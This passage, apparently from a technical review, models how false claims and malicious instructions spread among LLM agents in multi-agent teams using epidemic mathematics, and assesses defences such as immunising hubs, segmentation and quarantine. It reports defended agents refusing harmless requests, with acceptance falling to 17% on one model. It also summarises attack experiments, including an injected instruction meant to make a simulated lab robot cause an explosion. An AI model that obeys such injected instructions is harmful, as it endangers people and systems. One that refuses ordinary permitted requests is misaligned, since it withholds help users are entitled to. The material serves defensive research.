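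3. **Measure adoption for each kind of link.** Plant the failure in a sender, in the form it would normally take, and count how often the receiver adopts it. Subtract the rate in runs where the link carries a neutral message. Keep instructions to workers separate from reports to the orchestrator.
4. **Measure recovery for each type of agent.** This determines how many exposures a contact receives. If a worker adopts after 5.3% of messages and gets three of them before the sender recovers, T is 1 − 0.947³, or 0.15, provided that the exposures are independent.
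5. **Build the next-generation matrix and find its spectral radius.**
6. **Simulate the reach from every possible start.** For a one-off failure, keep each link with probability T, count the agents still connected to the starting one, and repeat this thousands of times. If agents can catch the failure again, simulate it step by step.

Entry (i, j) of a next-generation matrix is the expected number of type i agents infected by one agent of type j while nearly all other agents are susceptible. A type can be a role, such as "worker", or a single agent. *Mathematical epidemiology*, a review of the field, explains that when groups differ in susceptibility, counting the cases caused by one infected individual no longer gives the reproduction number, so the groups need separate entries. The spectral radius of the matrix combines these entries into the factor by which a small infection multiplies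 per generation in the long run.

Each column of the matrix adds up to the number of infections that one agent of that type causes. *Projecting a second wave of COVID-19 in Japan with variable interventions* works in reverse, reconstructing a matrix from separate reproduction numbers for a high-risk and a low-risk group. The columns of this matrix add up to those two numbers, and its largest eigenvalue is the reproduction number of the whole population.

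### An orchestrator and 20 workers

Suppose an orchestrator is linked to 20 workers that have no links to one another, and T is 0.15 in both directions. The matrix by role is:

| | Caused by the orchestrator | Caused by one worker |
|---|---|---|
| Infections of the orchestrator | 0 | 0.15 |
| Infections of workers | 20 × 0.15 = 3 | 0 |

An infected orchestrator infects three workers on average, and each has a 15% chance of reinfecting it. The expected number of infections therefore multiplies by 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 every two generations. The spectral radius is the average factor per generation, √0.45 ≈ 0.67.

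If agents can catch the failure only once, we can calculate the reach exactly. A failure that starts in the orchestrator reaches 1 + 3 = 4 agents on average, the orchestrator and three workers. One that starts in a worker infects the orchestrator 15% of the time, and the orchestrator can then infect the 19 other workers, so the average is 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 19 × 0.15), or about 1.6.

*Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) gives a shortcut for larger networks. If K is the matrix by agent and I is the identity matrix, then (I − K)⁻¹ adds up the contributions of routes of every length through the network. For the star of 21 agents, this gives an average of 7.3 infections from the orchestrator and 2.1 from a worker. Both are above the exact values because the sum includes routes that return to an agent already infected. Draief and colleagues allow the same repeats when they derive their upper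 limit on reach. The shortcut is therefore a quick, pessimistic check when the spectral radius of K is below one. It doesn't work when the radius is one or more, because the sum no longer converges.

Suppose all 21 agents now read from and write to a shared board, with T still 0.15 for each pair. Each agent then has 20 contacts, so the spectral radius rises to 20 × 0.15 = 3.

A system this small also allows an exact check of how far the failure would spread. If each infected agent has one independent chance to infect each contact, the links that transmit form a random graph, as *Percolation and Epidemic Processes in One-Dimensional Small-World Networks* (2021) notes. The probability that the first agent infects nobody is 0.85²⁰, or 3.9%, and the probability that it infects only one agent, which then infects nobody else, is 0.6%. Including the other small outbreaks, the failure dies out early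 in about 5% of cases. In the other 95%, it reaches about 20 of the 21 agents on average.

| Where the failure starts | Average reach, star only | Average reach, star and board |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 1.6 | 19 |
| The orchestrator | 4.0 | 19 |
| A document that all 21 agents read | 4.6 | 19 |

The last row assumes that each agent has a 15% chance of adopting the failure directly from the document. Operators should include shared sources like this among the possible starting points of a failure. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), factual errors in the shared input lowered teams' accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, while errors given to a single agent lowered it by 2 to 4.

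The spectral radius can exceed 1 even when only some workers share the board. If seven of the 20 share it and the rest have only their link to the orchestrator, the radius is 1.09. An operator who overlooked the board would still calculate 0.67.

If agents can catch a failure only once, a spectral radius slightly above one doesn't prove that an outbreak can grow, because the matrix also counts infections passed back to the agent they came from. On the earlier random network with four contacts per agent and a T of 2/7, the spectral radius is 1.14, but every outbreak stays small. The simulation in step 6 avoids this problem.

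Sampling error can matter more than the choice of method. If 15 of 100 exposed agents adopt the failure, the 95% confidence interval for T runs from about 9% to 23%. The spectral radius of the star could then be between 0.42 and 1.04, and the average reach from the orchestrator between 2.9 and 5.7 agents. With the board, the radius would be between 1.9 and 4.7. A hundred exposures are enough to show that the board is above the threshold, but not quite enough to show that the star is below it. A board with 21 agents is below the threshold only if T is under 0.05, and showing that with 95% confidence takes 59 exposures with no adoptions.

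### Can measurements of single agents predict a whole team?

Yu, Lu and colleagues measure how errors pass between agents with a method called REPA. They run each task twice, once normally and once with an inserted error. A language model then compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input changed and how much its output changed. It gives separate scores, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and irrelevant content. From these scores, they fit two sets of multipliers for each agent. One set describes how upstream errors change the agent's input, and the other describes how changes in its input affect its output.

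To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies these numbers along each route through the workflow and adds the results. If one agent passes on 0.8 of a change and the next passes on 0.5, that route carries 0.4. A second route carrying 0.2 would bring the total to 0.6. REPA counts repeated rounds as separate steps, so messages only go forward and every route is finite. The sum over routes can show which of two workflows is more vulnerable, while the spectral radius can't because it is zero for every network of this kind.

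The experiments covered three Qwen models and six workflows, including chains, debates and meshes. REPA predicted how strongly an error would change the final output in each test condition. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the measured effects was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A simpler method, which predicts the final effect directly from the inserted error without following the workflow, averaged 0.47.

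REPA was much worse at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the simpler method. Results also varied by subject. The rank correlation was 0.93 and the average error 0.02 on questions about DNA, while on photosynthesis the correlation was still 0.82 but the error was 0.39. An operator could use such predictions to choose which of several workflows to examine first, but not to guarantee that an error will stay below a certain level.

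Yu, Lu and colleagues recommend about 100 measurements per agent. With 100 measurements, the range of repeated estimates was 19% to 24% as wide as with five. Random sampling alone would narrow the range to √(5/100), or 22%, so the result shows that noise shrinks as expected, not that the estimates are accurate. The test also used a simpler measure based on overlapping sentences, instead of the scores behind the main predictions. Those scores have a weakness too, because the model that assigned them had access to information about the inserted error, although it was instructed to ignore it.

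REPA doesn't predict reach directly because it scores changes in an agent's text, and the text can change without the agent adopting the error. A reviewer that rejects a false claim at length may change its output more than a coder that accepts the claim without comment. REPA's method of measuring agents separately and combining the results along the workflow is still useful for estimating reach if adoption rates replace the text scores.

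*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates, after a run has finished, the risk that each agent is wrong. Many earlier methods assume that a wrong message can only raise the receiver's risk, and the equation that Xie and colleagues fitted to teams of five agents has the same property. This method instead learns two effects for each message, one for when the sender is right and one for when it is wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk. A wrong message can then lower the receiver's risk, for example when the receiver's answer shows that it noticed and corrected the mistake.

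The method was tested on teams of four small Qwen3 agents and scored by AUROC, the chance that a wrong final answer gets a higher risk estimate than a correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. The method beat the established baseline by about 0.05 on average. In chains, about 0.03 of the gain came from tracking risk over several steps rather than only from the immediate sender. But for the smallest model on medical questions, the scores were between 0.49 and 0.53, close to guessing. Because the method uses the receiver's answer, it can flag suspect runs but can't predict how far a failure will spread before it happens.

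### Reproduction numbers without a threshold

Two other studies each calculate a single number for a whole team and wrongly treat a value of 1 as the boundary between decline and growth.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) estimates how likely each agent is to adopt each other agent's claims, then adds up these probabilities and divides by the number of agents to get the average number of infections per agent. This average equals the spectral radius when all agents are alike, but not when they differ. For the star with 20 workers, the average is 40 × 0.15/21, or 0.29, while the spectral radius is 0.67. If T were 0.3, the average would be 0.57 and the spectral radius 1.34, so a failure that agents can catch repeatedly could persist even though the average is below 1.

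In the experiments, six agents running GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max discussed 1,317 factual questions for five rounds while under attack. On a ring, the reported reproduction number was 0.86, but the rate of false claims was 1.18 times as high in the last round as in the first. On a network with hubs, a defence lowered the reproduction number to 0.92, but false claims still grew by a factor of 1.12.

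For the ring, a more likely explanation than averaging over dissimilar agents is that agents keep making new mistakes, since every agent there has the same number of contacts. Jamshidi's equations include new mistakes as a separate term. Suppose 8% of claims are false at first, each round carries over 0.86 of the previous round's rate, and new mistakes add 1.5 percentage points per round. The rate then rises to 9.2% by the fifth round and levels off near 11%, even though each round passes on fewer errors than it had. The total can therefore grow even when the reproduction number is below one, because that number only limits how far existing errors multiply.

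Some of the reported values don't behave like reproduction numbers. A single agent has a value of 0.34, although it has no other agent to infect. Two tables give different values, 0.34 and 0.04, for teams that weren't under attack and had no defence. The size of a "cascade" reaches 7.6 in a team that otherwise had six agents, so it can't be a count of different agents. The values may be useful for comparing conditions within this study, but an operator shouldn't use one as the threshold.

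*Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) studies three agents that judge one another's answers. Each agent chooses among five ways of answering, such as reasoning step by step, and shifts towards those that win. Liu measures one agent's influence on another as the relative change in the second agent's preferences after 20 rounds of judging. Liu then puts these influences in a matrix, with 1s on the diagonal to represent each agent keeping its own preferences.

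A diagonal entry in a next-generation matrix counts new infections, and an agent that merely stays infected causes none. The ones on the diagonal of Liu's matrix represent agents staying infected, and they raise the spectral radius by exactly one. Liu acknowledges that any positive influence between agents then puts the radius above one. Strictly, the influence has to form a loop, because a one-way chain gives a radius of exactly one. For the three agents, the measured radius was 1.391, which Liu classifies as a cascade. Without the ones it would be 0.391, well below the usual threshold of one.

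When coin flips replaced the judges in a control experiment, random drift alone produced an average influence of 0.134, compared with 0.202 for real judges. A matrix with 0.134 in every off-diagonal entry has a spectral radius of about 1.27, so coin flips would also be classified as a cascade. Liu ran the three agents in a fully connected team, and their preferences became more concentrated, as predicted. But entropy, the measure of diversity, fell by only 0.020 on a scale that goes up to 1.609, and random drift away from nearly equal preferences would also lower it.

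### Where estimates go wrong

Averaging transmission rates across different links can hide which starting point leads to the largest failures. Suppose workers in the star adopt 45% of the orchestrator's false claims, while the orchestrator adopts only 5% of theirs. The spectral radius is √(20 × 0.45 × 0.05), again 0.67. But a failure that starts in the orchestrator now reaches 10 agents on average instead of 4, and one that starts in a worker reaches 1.5. Averaging the two rates would give a T of 0.25 and a prediction of only 6 agents for a failure that starts in the orchestrator. In the experiments with CrewAI and LangGraph, errors spread easily from the coordinator and rarely from a worker, which suggests that such differences are common.

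Treating repeated exposures as independent can cause an even larger error. The board example assumed that an agent that resists one infected colleague still has a 15% chance of adopting the failure from the next. Suppose instead that 15% of agents adopt it the first time they see it and the others never do. A test with one exposure per agent would still find a 15% adoption rate, and the initial growth factor would still be 3. But every susceptible agent adopts the failure after the first agent's post, so it spreads no further. The average reach is 1 + 20 × 0.15, or 4 agents, instead of 19.

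The operator can test which assumption is more accurate by exposing agents that resisted once to a second sender, and then to a third. If about 15% adopt each time, the exposures are roughly independent. If almost none do, the calculation should treat resistance as a fixed trait. If the share rises with each exposure, the failure behaves like a complex contagion, and a growth factor based on single exposures may be far too low.

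Jamshidi's results hint that exposures aren't independent. When the number of agents without a defence rose from 3 to 12, the reported reproduction number rose only from 0.89 to 1.31. If every agent read every other agent's messages, constant adoption rates would have made the reproduction number 5.5 times as large. Agents may give each message less weight when they receive more of them, as in Xie and colleagues' mesh. The operator should therefore measure adoption while agents receive their normal number of messages, and measure it again after adding links.

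Measuring only the first hop can overestimate a failure's reach, because later agents may pass it on less often. In *Mind Viruses*, the first agent passed it on in 61% of meetings and later agents in about 50%. Using 61% for every hop gives a 0.7% chance of surviving ten hops in a single chain, but using 50% after the first hop gives 0.1%. In Liu's chain of three agents, influence fell from 0.254 on the first hop to 0.113 on the second, though drift as large as that in the coin-flip control could account for much of the difference. Following the failure for at least two hops, and using the later rates for all agents except the first, removes most of this error.

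A growth factor below one doesn't make a small system safe. In the star it is 0.67, yet a failure that starts in the orchestrator has a 17% chance of infecting at least five of the 20 workers. Instead of relying on the threshold, the operator can decide how many infected agents would be acceptable and compare that number with the simulated outcomes. In the star, about 98% of runs that start at the orchestrator stay within a limit of six infected workers, but more than half exceed a limit of two.

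## How can the reach of a failure be reduced, and at what cost?

If the estimated reach is too high, an operator can remove links, make some agents immune, divide the system into segments, or correct and isolate infected agents faster. Researchers have tried sparser networks, safety instructions and planted memories on teams of language models. The predictions below for protecting hubs, separating segments and quarantining agents come from equations and simulations without language models. Many of these measures also hinder useful work, because the links that carry mistakes also carry corrections and good ideas.

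### How few links can a team manage with?

Niu and colleagues ask whether a network can have enough links for agents to check one another's answers but too few for errors to multiply.

A simple vote measures the benefit of links. Each agent takes its own answer and one from each of its contacts, then adopts the majority answer, breaking ties at random. The answers are independent, and each has the same probability p, above one half, of being correct. If p is 0.65, an agent with four contacts is right 76% of the time, and one with 16 contacts is right 90% of the time. Every agent must have at least k_min contacts, the smallest number that meets a chosen accuracy target.

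The cost of links depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the probability that an exposure leads an agent to adopt the claim and pass it on. It equals the share of agents that don't already have a correction in their context, multiplied by the chance that an exposed agent adopts the claim before rejecting it. The second, τ, is the average number of times an infected agent exposes a given contact before it is corrected. If both are the same throughout the network,

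R = qτλ₁

where λ₁ is the spectral radius of the contact network. If every agent has at least k_min contacts, the average number of contacts is also at least k_min. The spectral radius is never below the average, so

R ≥ qτk_min

If the right-hand side is one or more, no network can meet the accuracy target and keep R below one. If it is less than one, the best choice is a network where every agent has exactly k_min contacts, if such a network exists. More contacts are still safe as long as every agent has the same number and that number is below 1/(qτ).

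Niu and colleagues give an example with 32 agents, p = 0.65, an accuracy target of 90% and τ = 0.12, in which each agent needs at least 16 contacts.

| Chance that an exposure leads to adoption (q) | R with 16 contacts each | Equal numbers of contacts that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 to 31 (31 is the maximum possible) |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | none |

They also simulated the spread of a claim on such networks 500 times for each setting and counted an outbreak as large if it infected at least seven agents. When q was 1/3, the share of large outbreaks rose from 5% at 16 contacts to 20% at 30 contacts. When q was 2/3, it rose from 27% to 58%. The risk rose gradually, with no jump where R passes one, as expected in a system of 32 agents.

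The minimum degree depends strongly on how accurate the agents are. If each agent were right 75% of the time instead of 65%, the same vote would need only six contacts to be right 90% of the time. R could then be as low as 0.48 even with a q of 2/3, a value at which no network worked with the less accurate agents. Improving the individual agents may therefore help more than rearranging their links.

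The vote also relies on agents making independent mistakes, which is doubtful when they run the same model. If a shared gap in training makes all of them wrong on more than 10% of tasks, no number of contacts can bring accuracy up to 90%, and the extra links would still increase the risk of contagion.

### Does every extra link add exposure?

The theorem assumes that each new link adds as much exposure as the existing ones. This fits an agent that sends every result to all its contacts, but not one that handles one conversation at a time and has to divide its messages among its contacts.

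Suppose an infected agent can cause b exposures in total before it is corrected, however many contacts it has. With k contacts, each receives b/k exposures, so

R = q × k × b/k = qb

The number of contacts cancels out of R. Niu and colleagues prove that this holds for any network in which every agent has someone to send to, even if some agents have far more contacts than others. If b is 1.8 and q is 1/3, R is 0.6 whether each agent has 8 contacts or 30.

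Density can still affect outbreak size. In simulations with a fixed budget and an R of 1.2, the share of large outbreaks ranged from 16% to 28% depending on the number of contacts. One likely reason is that an agent with few contacts wastes more of its messages on agents that already have the claim.

Real agents may fall between the two cases, because receivers also have limited attention. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the fitted transmission rate for each link fell from 0.92 per round when agents read one other agent to 0.37 when they read four. Four links therefore carried only about 1.6 times as much transmission as one, so removing three quarters of the links might reduce R by much less than a factor of four.

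### What did the experiment with grok-4.3 test?

Niu and colleagues also compared three networks of six grok-4.3 agents: the ring whose results appeared earlier, a network where each agent had four contacts, and one where every agent was linked to every other.

| Contacts per agent | Agents directly infected by the first one | Share of exposed contacts that adopted | Share of the other five agents ever infected |
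|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

The first two columns of results cover 36 tasks, and the last covers the 12 tasks followed until the spread stopped. Direct infections rose in exact proportion to the number of contacts, as expected if each link adds the same exposure.

But the design of the experiment fixed these numbers in advance. As on the ring, the model always followed the displayed reliability scores, so only two of the six agents could adopt the false answer. The researchers rotated the scores and the starting agent evenly, so on average one in three contacts had to be vulnerable. Multiplying 2, 4 and 5 by one third gives the observed results.

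The same rule explains why reach stopped rising after four contacts. Once the false answer had reached both vulnerable agents, extra links could not spread it further. The experiment therefore confirms only that more links expose more agents, and Niu and colleagues say that it provides no evidence of an ideal density between the extremes.

### Do moderately sparse teams work best?

An experiment with GPT-3.5, an older model, provides some evidence of such an ideal density. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to teams of six agents. They started with a fully connected team and removed links at random until only a chain remained.

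To measure the spread of errors, the study took 500 questions that the team of agents had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and recorded whether the team's final answer became wrong. To measure the spread of good ideas, it took 500 questions that the team had got wrong and gave one agent the correct answer. It then averaged the results over the agents, giving less weight to those with more links.

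On this measure, the chain was up to 19% less sensitive to errors than the fully connected team, but the fully connected team was 10.5% more responsive to correct answers than the chain. Accuracy on the questions was highest at intermediate densities. Because the weighting discounts well-connected agents, the unweighted differences between dense and sparse teams were probably larger.

Sparse teams aren't always safer. In a later test with GPT-4o in the same study, Shen and colleagues put an adversarial prompt into one agent. Accuracy fell by up to 11.8% in simple networks such as chains and trees, but by only 1.24% in networks that their method had designed for each question. In a chain, an attacked agent may also cut off later agents from the correct answers produced before it. Shen and colleagues recommend many links around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which requires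 knowing in advance which agents are accurate. Their method estimates this from the agents' roles and the question.

Removing links can also backfire under complex contagion, because a sparser network can be easier to overturn.

### Who should be protected first?

An operator can keep the links and make some agents immune to a particular failure. For the pandas claim, an agent is immune if it always checks the package registry and ignores what other agents say about versions.

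Suppose a randomly chosen share f of agents is immune. An infected agent then has only 1 − f as many contacts that it can infect, so R falls to R(1 − f). To bring it below one, f must exceed

1 − 1/R

Suppose each agent has four contacts and the transmission and recovery rates are equal. Under mixing, R is 4, so 75% of agents must be immune to prevent a large outbreak. On a random network with fixed contacts, T is one half and R is 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so 33% is enough. An operator who applied the mixing model to the fixed network would protect more than twice as many agents as necessary.

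Imperfect protection widens this gap. If a check makes only 60% of the agents that use it immune, 56% of agents in the network must use it to contain a failure. Under mixing, the check would not contain the failure even if every agent used it.

When agents have unequal numbers of contacts, it matters which ones are immune. In the earlier population, 90% of agents have two contacts and 10%, the hubs, have 22. If T is 0.25, R is 0.25 × 48/4 = 3, so random protection has to cover 67% of agents to bring R down to one. If all the hubs are immune instead, the failure can spread only between agents with two contacts. A link leads to such an agent 45% of the time, and that agent has one other link, so R falls to 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.11. Protecting about 70% of the hubs, or 7% of all agents, would be enough to bring R down to one.

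This requires a list of the hubs, which an operator may not have if agents also deal with other organisations. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* proposes acquaintance immunisation for such cases: choose agents at random, then protect a random contact of each. This favours hubs, which make up 10% of agents in the example but hold 55% of link ends. *Improving immunization strategies* (2007) reports that the method typically has to protect 20–25% of a population, fewer than random protection but more than direct targeting. The formula for large random networks gives about 17% here:

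| Agents to protect | Share of agents needed | Share of all link ends they hold | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 67% | 67% | nothing |
| Random contacts of random agents | 17% | 44% | one contact of each sampled agent |
| Hubs | 7% | 38% | which agents are hubs |

Targeting can reduce the work of checking messages by much less than it reduces the number of protected agents (third column). If protected agents must check every message they receive and all links carry equal traffic, protecting 7% of agents means checking 38% of messages. That is a little over half the work of random protection, for about a tenth as many agents. Targeting saves much more if the cost is mainly per agent, for example if protected agents need a more expensive model.

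*Epidemic processes in complex networks* describes another local method, which protects the agents along a random path from contact to contact. Such a path visits agents in proportion to their number of contacts, so the method works as well as acquaintance immunisation. When messages travel mainly one way, it is probably best to protect a contact whose output the sampled agent reads. This favours agents with many readers, whereas protecting a contact that reads the sampled agent's output favours agents that read many others and may infect no one.

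Protecting hubs also helps against committed minorities, because they needed the fewest agents to overturn a convention when they occupied the hubs. But the percentages in the table are for simple contagion and for failures that agents can catch only once. If agents can catch the failure again, the operator generally has to protect more of them.

### Can segments contain an outbreak?

Segmentation divides a system into groups that can't pass anything to one another. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) calculates its effect on a large random network in which agents have c contacts on average. If each link transmits with probability T, R is cT, because the variation in agents' number of contacts on such a network exactly offsets the link back to the source. A large outbreak is possible only if cT is above one, and its reach S is the same as under mixing with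 the same R.

If the operator divides the agents into m equal segments, an outbreak that starts in one agent stays in that agent's segment and reaches at most about S/m of all agents. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 4,000 agents with a cT of 2. Large outbreaks reached 80% of all agents without segments, 40% with two segments, 20% with four and 5% with 16.

This calculation assumes that agents keep the same number of links, all within their own segment. Each segment is therefore as vulnerable as the original system but contains fewer agents. If the operator instead deleted the links between segments without replacing them, dividing the system into two segments would halve cT to one and dividing it into four would reduce it to 0.5, which rules out large outbreaks. This would remove half of all links with two segments and three quarters with four.

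The limit of S/m applies to each starting point separately. Suppose 1% of the 4,000 agents make the same mistake independently, perhaps because they share a model. Each of the 16 segments then has 2.5 starting points on average, and the mistake takes off in about 86% of segments. It reaches about 69% of all agents, compared with 5% from a single start. Segmentation therefore works best against failures that start in one place, such as a single corrupted file.

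Even a low rate of infection between segments can remove the protection. In the example with 16 segments, a large outbreak infects about 200 of the 250 agents in a segment. A single infection in another segment starts a large outbreak there about 80% of the time. So the failure can keep spreading to new segments if those 200 agents cause an average of 1.25 infections outside their segment, or one for every 160 infected agents.

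Nagaraj and Lee point out that failures can still spread through messages if an operator separates credentials and tools but lets all the agents write to one another. Suppose an infected agent infects 0.8 others on average through shared tools, which is too few for a large outbreak. If it also infects another 0.4 through persuasive messages, R rises to 1.2 and an outbreak can reach 31% of agents. If it infects 0.8 through messages, R is 1.6 and an outbreak can reach 64%.

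These numbers depend on the assumption that an agent infected by message can also infect others through tools. If it can only pass on the message, the averages for the two routes can't be added in this way, and a large outbreak needs at least one route by which each infected agent infects more than one other on average. The right assumption depends on the failure. An agent persuaded to write a false claim into a shared file spreads it by both routes, but an agent persuaded to make a payment may spread nothing.

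Nagaraj and Lee suggest labeling each instruction with its source and ensuring that a request from another agent doesn't carry the authority of the person that agent works for. They also suggest running different models in different agents, so that an attack on one is less likely to work on the next. They expect this to help more against technical attacks than against persuasion, since a persuasive message targets a task rather than particular software. Their model uses illustrative parameters, so it shows how the controls could work but not how effective they would be in a real system.

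### How fast must correction be?

In the model of Niu and colleagues, correction can lower R in three ways. An agent can check a fact before any false claim arrives, which reduces the share of susceptible agents. It can reject a false claim after receiving it but before passing it on, which reduces the chance of adoption. Or someone can correct the agent after it has adopted the claim, which raises the recovery rate γ and shortens the time the agent spends infecting others.

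The following example starts from an R of 1.6, with no checks and every exposed agent adopting the claim:

| Measure | Part of R that changes | R |
|---|---|---|
| No correction beyond the existing recovery rate | none | 1.60 |
| Susceptible agents check the fact after 20 hours on average and remember it for 10 | susceptible share falls to 67% | 1.07 |
| Half of exposed agents reject the claim before passing it on | chance of adoption falls to 50% | 0.80 |
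| Infected agents recover twice as fast | infectious time halves | 0.80 |
| All three measures | all three | 0.27 |

The effects of these measures multiply, so several moderate measures can do as much as one very strict one. The first two protect the agent that receives a claim, while the third limits the agent that sends it. Checks are therefore most useful for agents that read from many sources, and fast correction for agents with many readers.

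With fixed contacts, faster recovery has a smaller proportional effect than the table suggests. If β and γ are equal and each agent has four contacts, doubling γ reduces T from 1/2 to 1/3 and R from 1.5 to 1. Under mixing, the same change would halve R from 4 to 2.

Quarantine has the same effect as a fast recovery, except that it takes time to detect the infected agent and cut it off. Suppose the operator quarantines every infected agent exactly d hours after infection, unless it has already recovered. The probability that it infects a given contact before then is

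T = β/(β + γ) × (1 − e^(−(β + γ)d))

For β = γ = 0.1 per hour and four contacts per agent, this gives:

| Delay before quarantine | R, random network with fixed contacts | R, mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 3 hours | 0.68 | 1.04 |
| 5 hours | 0.95 | 1.57 |
| 10 hours | 1.30 | 2.53 |
| No quarantine | 1.50 | 4.00 |

Quarantine keeps R below one if the delay is less than about 5.5 hours on the network, or 2.9 hours under mixing. It achieves little after a ten-hour delay, which is as long as the average infectious period, because many agents have already recovered or infected their contacts by then.

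The more infected agents an operator misses, the faster it must quarantine the ones it finds. If it could quarantine agents immediately, finding one third of the infected agents on the network would be enough. With a two-hour delay, it would have to find about half, and with a four-hour delay, about three quarters.

Delay does even more harm if nobody isolates any agents until someone notices the outbreak as a whole. At the growth rates found earlier for this example (0.1 per hour on the network and 0.3 under mixing), an early outbreak would grow 11-fold in 24 hours on the network and more than 1,300-fold under mixing, if there were enough agents to infect.

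Quarantining an agent doesn't stop the spread if its messages remain in a shared store. In the earlier example, a false note infected 12 agents in 24 hours. Deleting the note after two hours would reduce that number to one.

Some actions can't be undone after they are detected. Nagaraj and Lee prove that later review can't reduce irreversible harm, though this largely follows from their assumption that review always comes after the action. They propose removing the dangerous permission or limiting how many agents have it. For example, a coding agent without permission to delete a production database can't delete it even if the agent is infected. Correction still helps if it stops the failure from reaching agents that haven't acted yet.

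Quarantine also interrupts healthy agents. If a detector checks 1,000 healthy agents every hour and wrongly flags 1% of them, it isolates ten agents an hour. If clearing each one takes two hours, about 20 are out of action at any time. A more sensitive detector would isolate infected agents sooner but would probably also isolate more healthy ones.

### What do defences cost in cooperation?

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested the benefits and drawbacks of defences on language-model agents. They simulated a chemistry laboratory with seven agents, including a manager, a literature specialist and a robot operator. After the agents had started work, one of them received a malicious instruction designed to make the robot cause an explosion. The instruction usually had to pass through other agents to succeed, and they often reworded it.

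The researchers tested two kinds of defence. One was to give every agent safety instructions to be wary of suspicious messages. The other was to give agents "vaccines", which were false memories of receiving a malicious request and refusing it. These memories described different attacks from the one in the test. The passive version of each defence covered only refusal, while the active version also had the agent warn its colleagues.

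In a separate experiment, they gave agents harmless but unusual requests to see whether the defences made them less cooperative. The averages cover five OpenAI models from 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o:

| Defence | Simulations that ended in an explosion | Harmless unusual requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 13% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 12% | 61% |
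| Passive vaccines | 17% | 88% |
| Active vaccines | 10% | 88% |

Passive instructions cut explosions by 45% but also cut the acceptance of harmless requests by 40%. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that the instructions made agents more suspicious in general without helping them much to recognise attacks. Active vaccines cut explosions by 57% with no measurable loss of cooperation, so the trade-off in the paper's title is not inevitable. Vaccines may reduce cooperation less because they give the agent a specific example of what to refuse, but the experiment didn't test this explanation.

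The results behind these averages varied widely between models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two kinds of safety instruction raised the share of simulations that ended in an explosion from 14% to 28% and 33%. On the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% and 17%. A passive vaccine also prevented every explosion on that model and left acceptance at 92%. On GPT-4o mini, the same vaccine had no effect, and half of the simulations still ended in an explosion.

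Each combination of model and defence had only 36 simulations. Even the averages, which pool 180 simulations per defence, can't reliably distinguish active vaccines from either kind of instruction. An explosion is also an indirect measure of spread, because it depends on whether the malicious instruction reaches the robot operator. Peigné and colleagues also found that defended agents sent fewer compromised messages, which is more direct evidence that the defences limited contagion.

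Their measure of cooperation is also indirect, because an agent that refuses odd requests may still do its normal work well. The researchers recommend measuring the whole team's results instead. An operator can do this by running the team's usual tasks with and without the defence and comparing how many it completes correctly. The same test would show how much the warning in *Mind Viruses*, or a message filter like the one Xie and colleagues tested, reduces the team's performance.

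These defences target malicious instructions, and a suspicious agent would have little reason to object to an ordinary mistake such as the pandas claim. Requiring agents to check every version number against the registry is a better fit for such mistakes and adds one lookup per package. The check still depends on an up-to-date source, which the DeepSeek agent in the study by Sharma and colleagues twice lacked.
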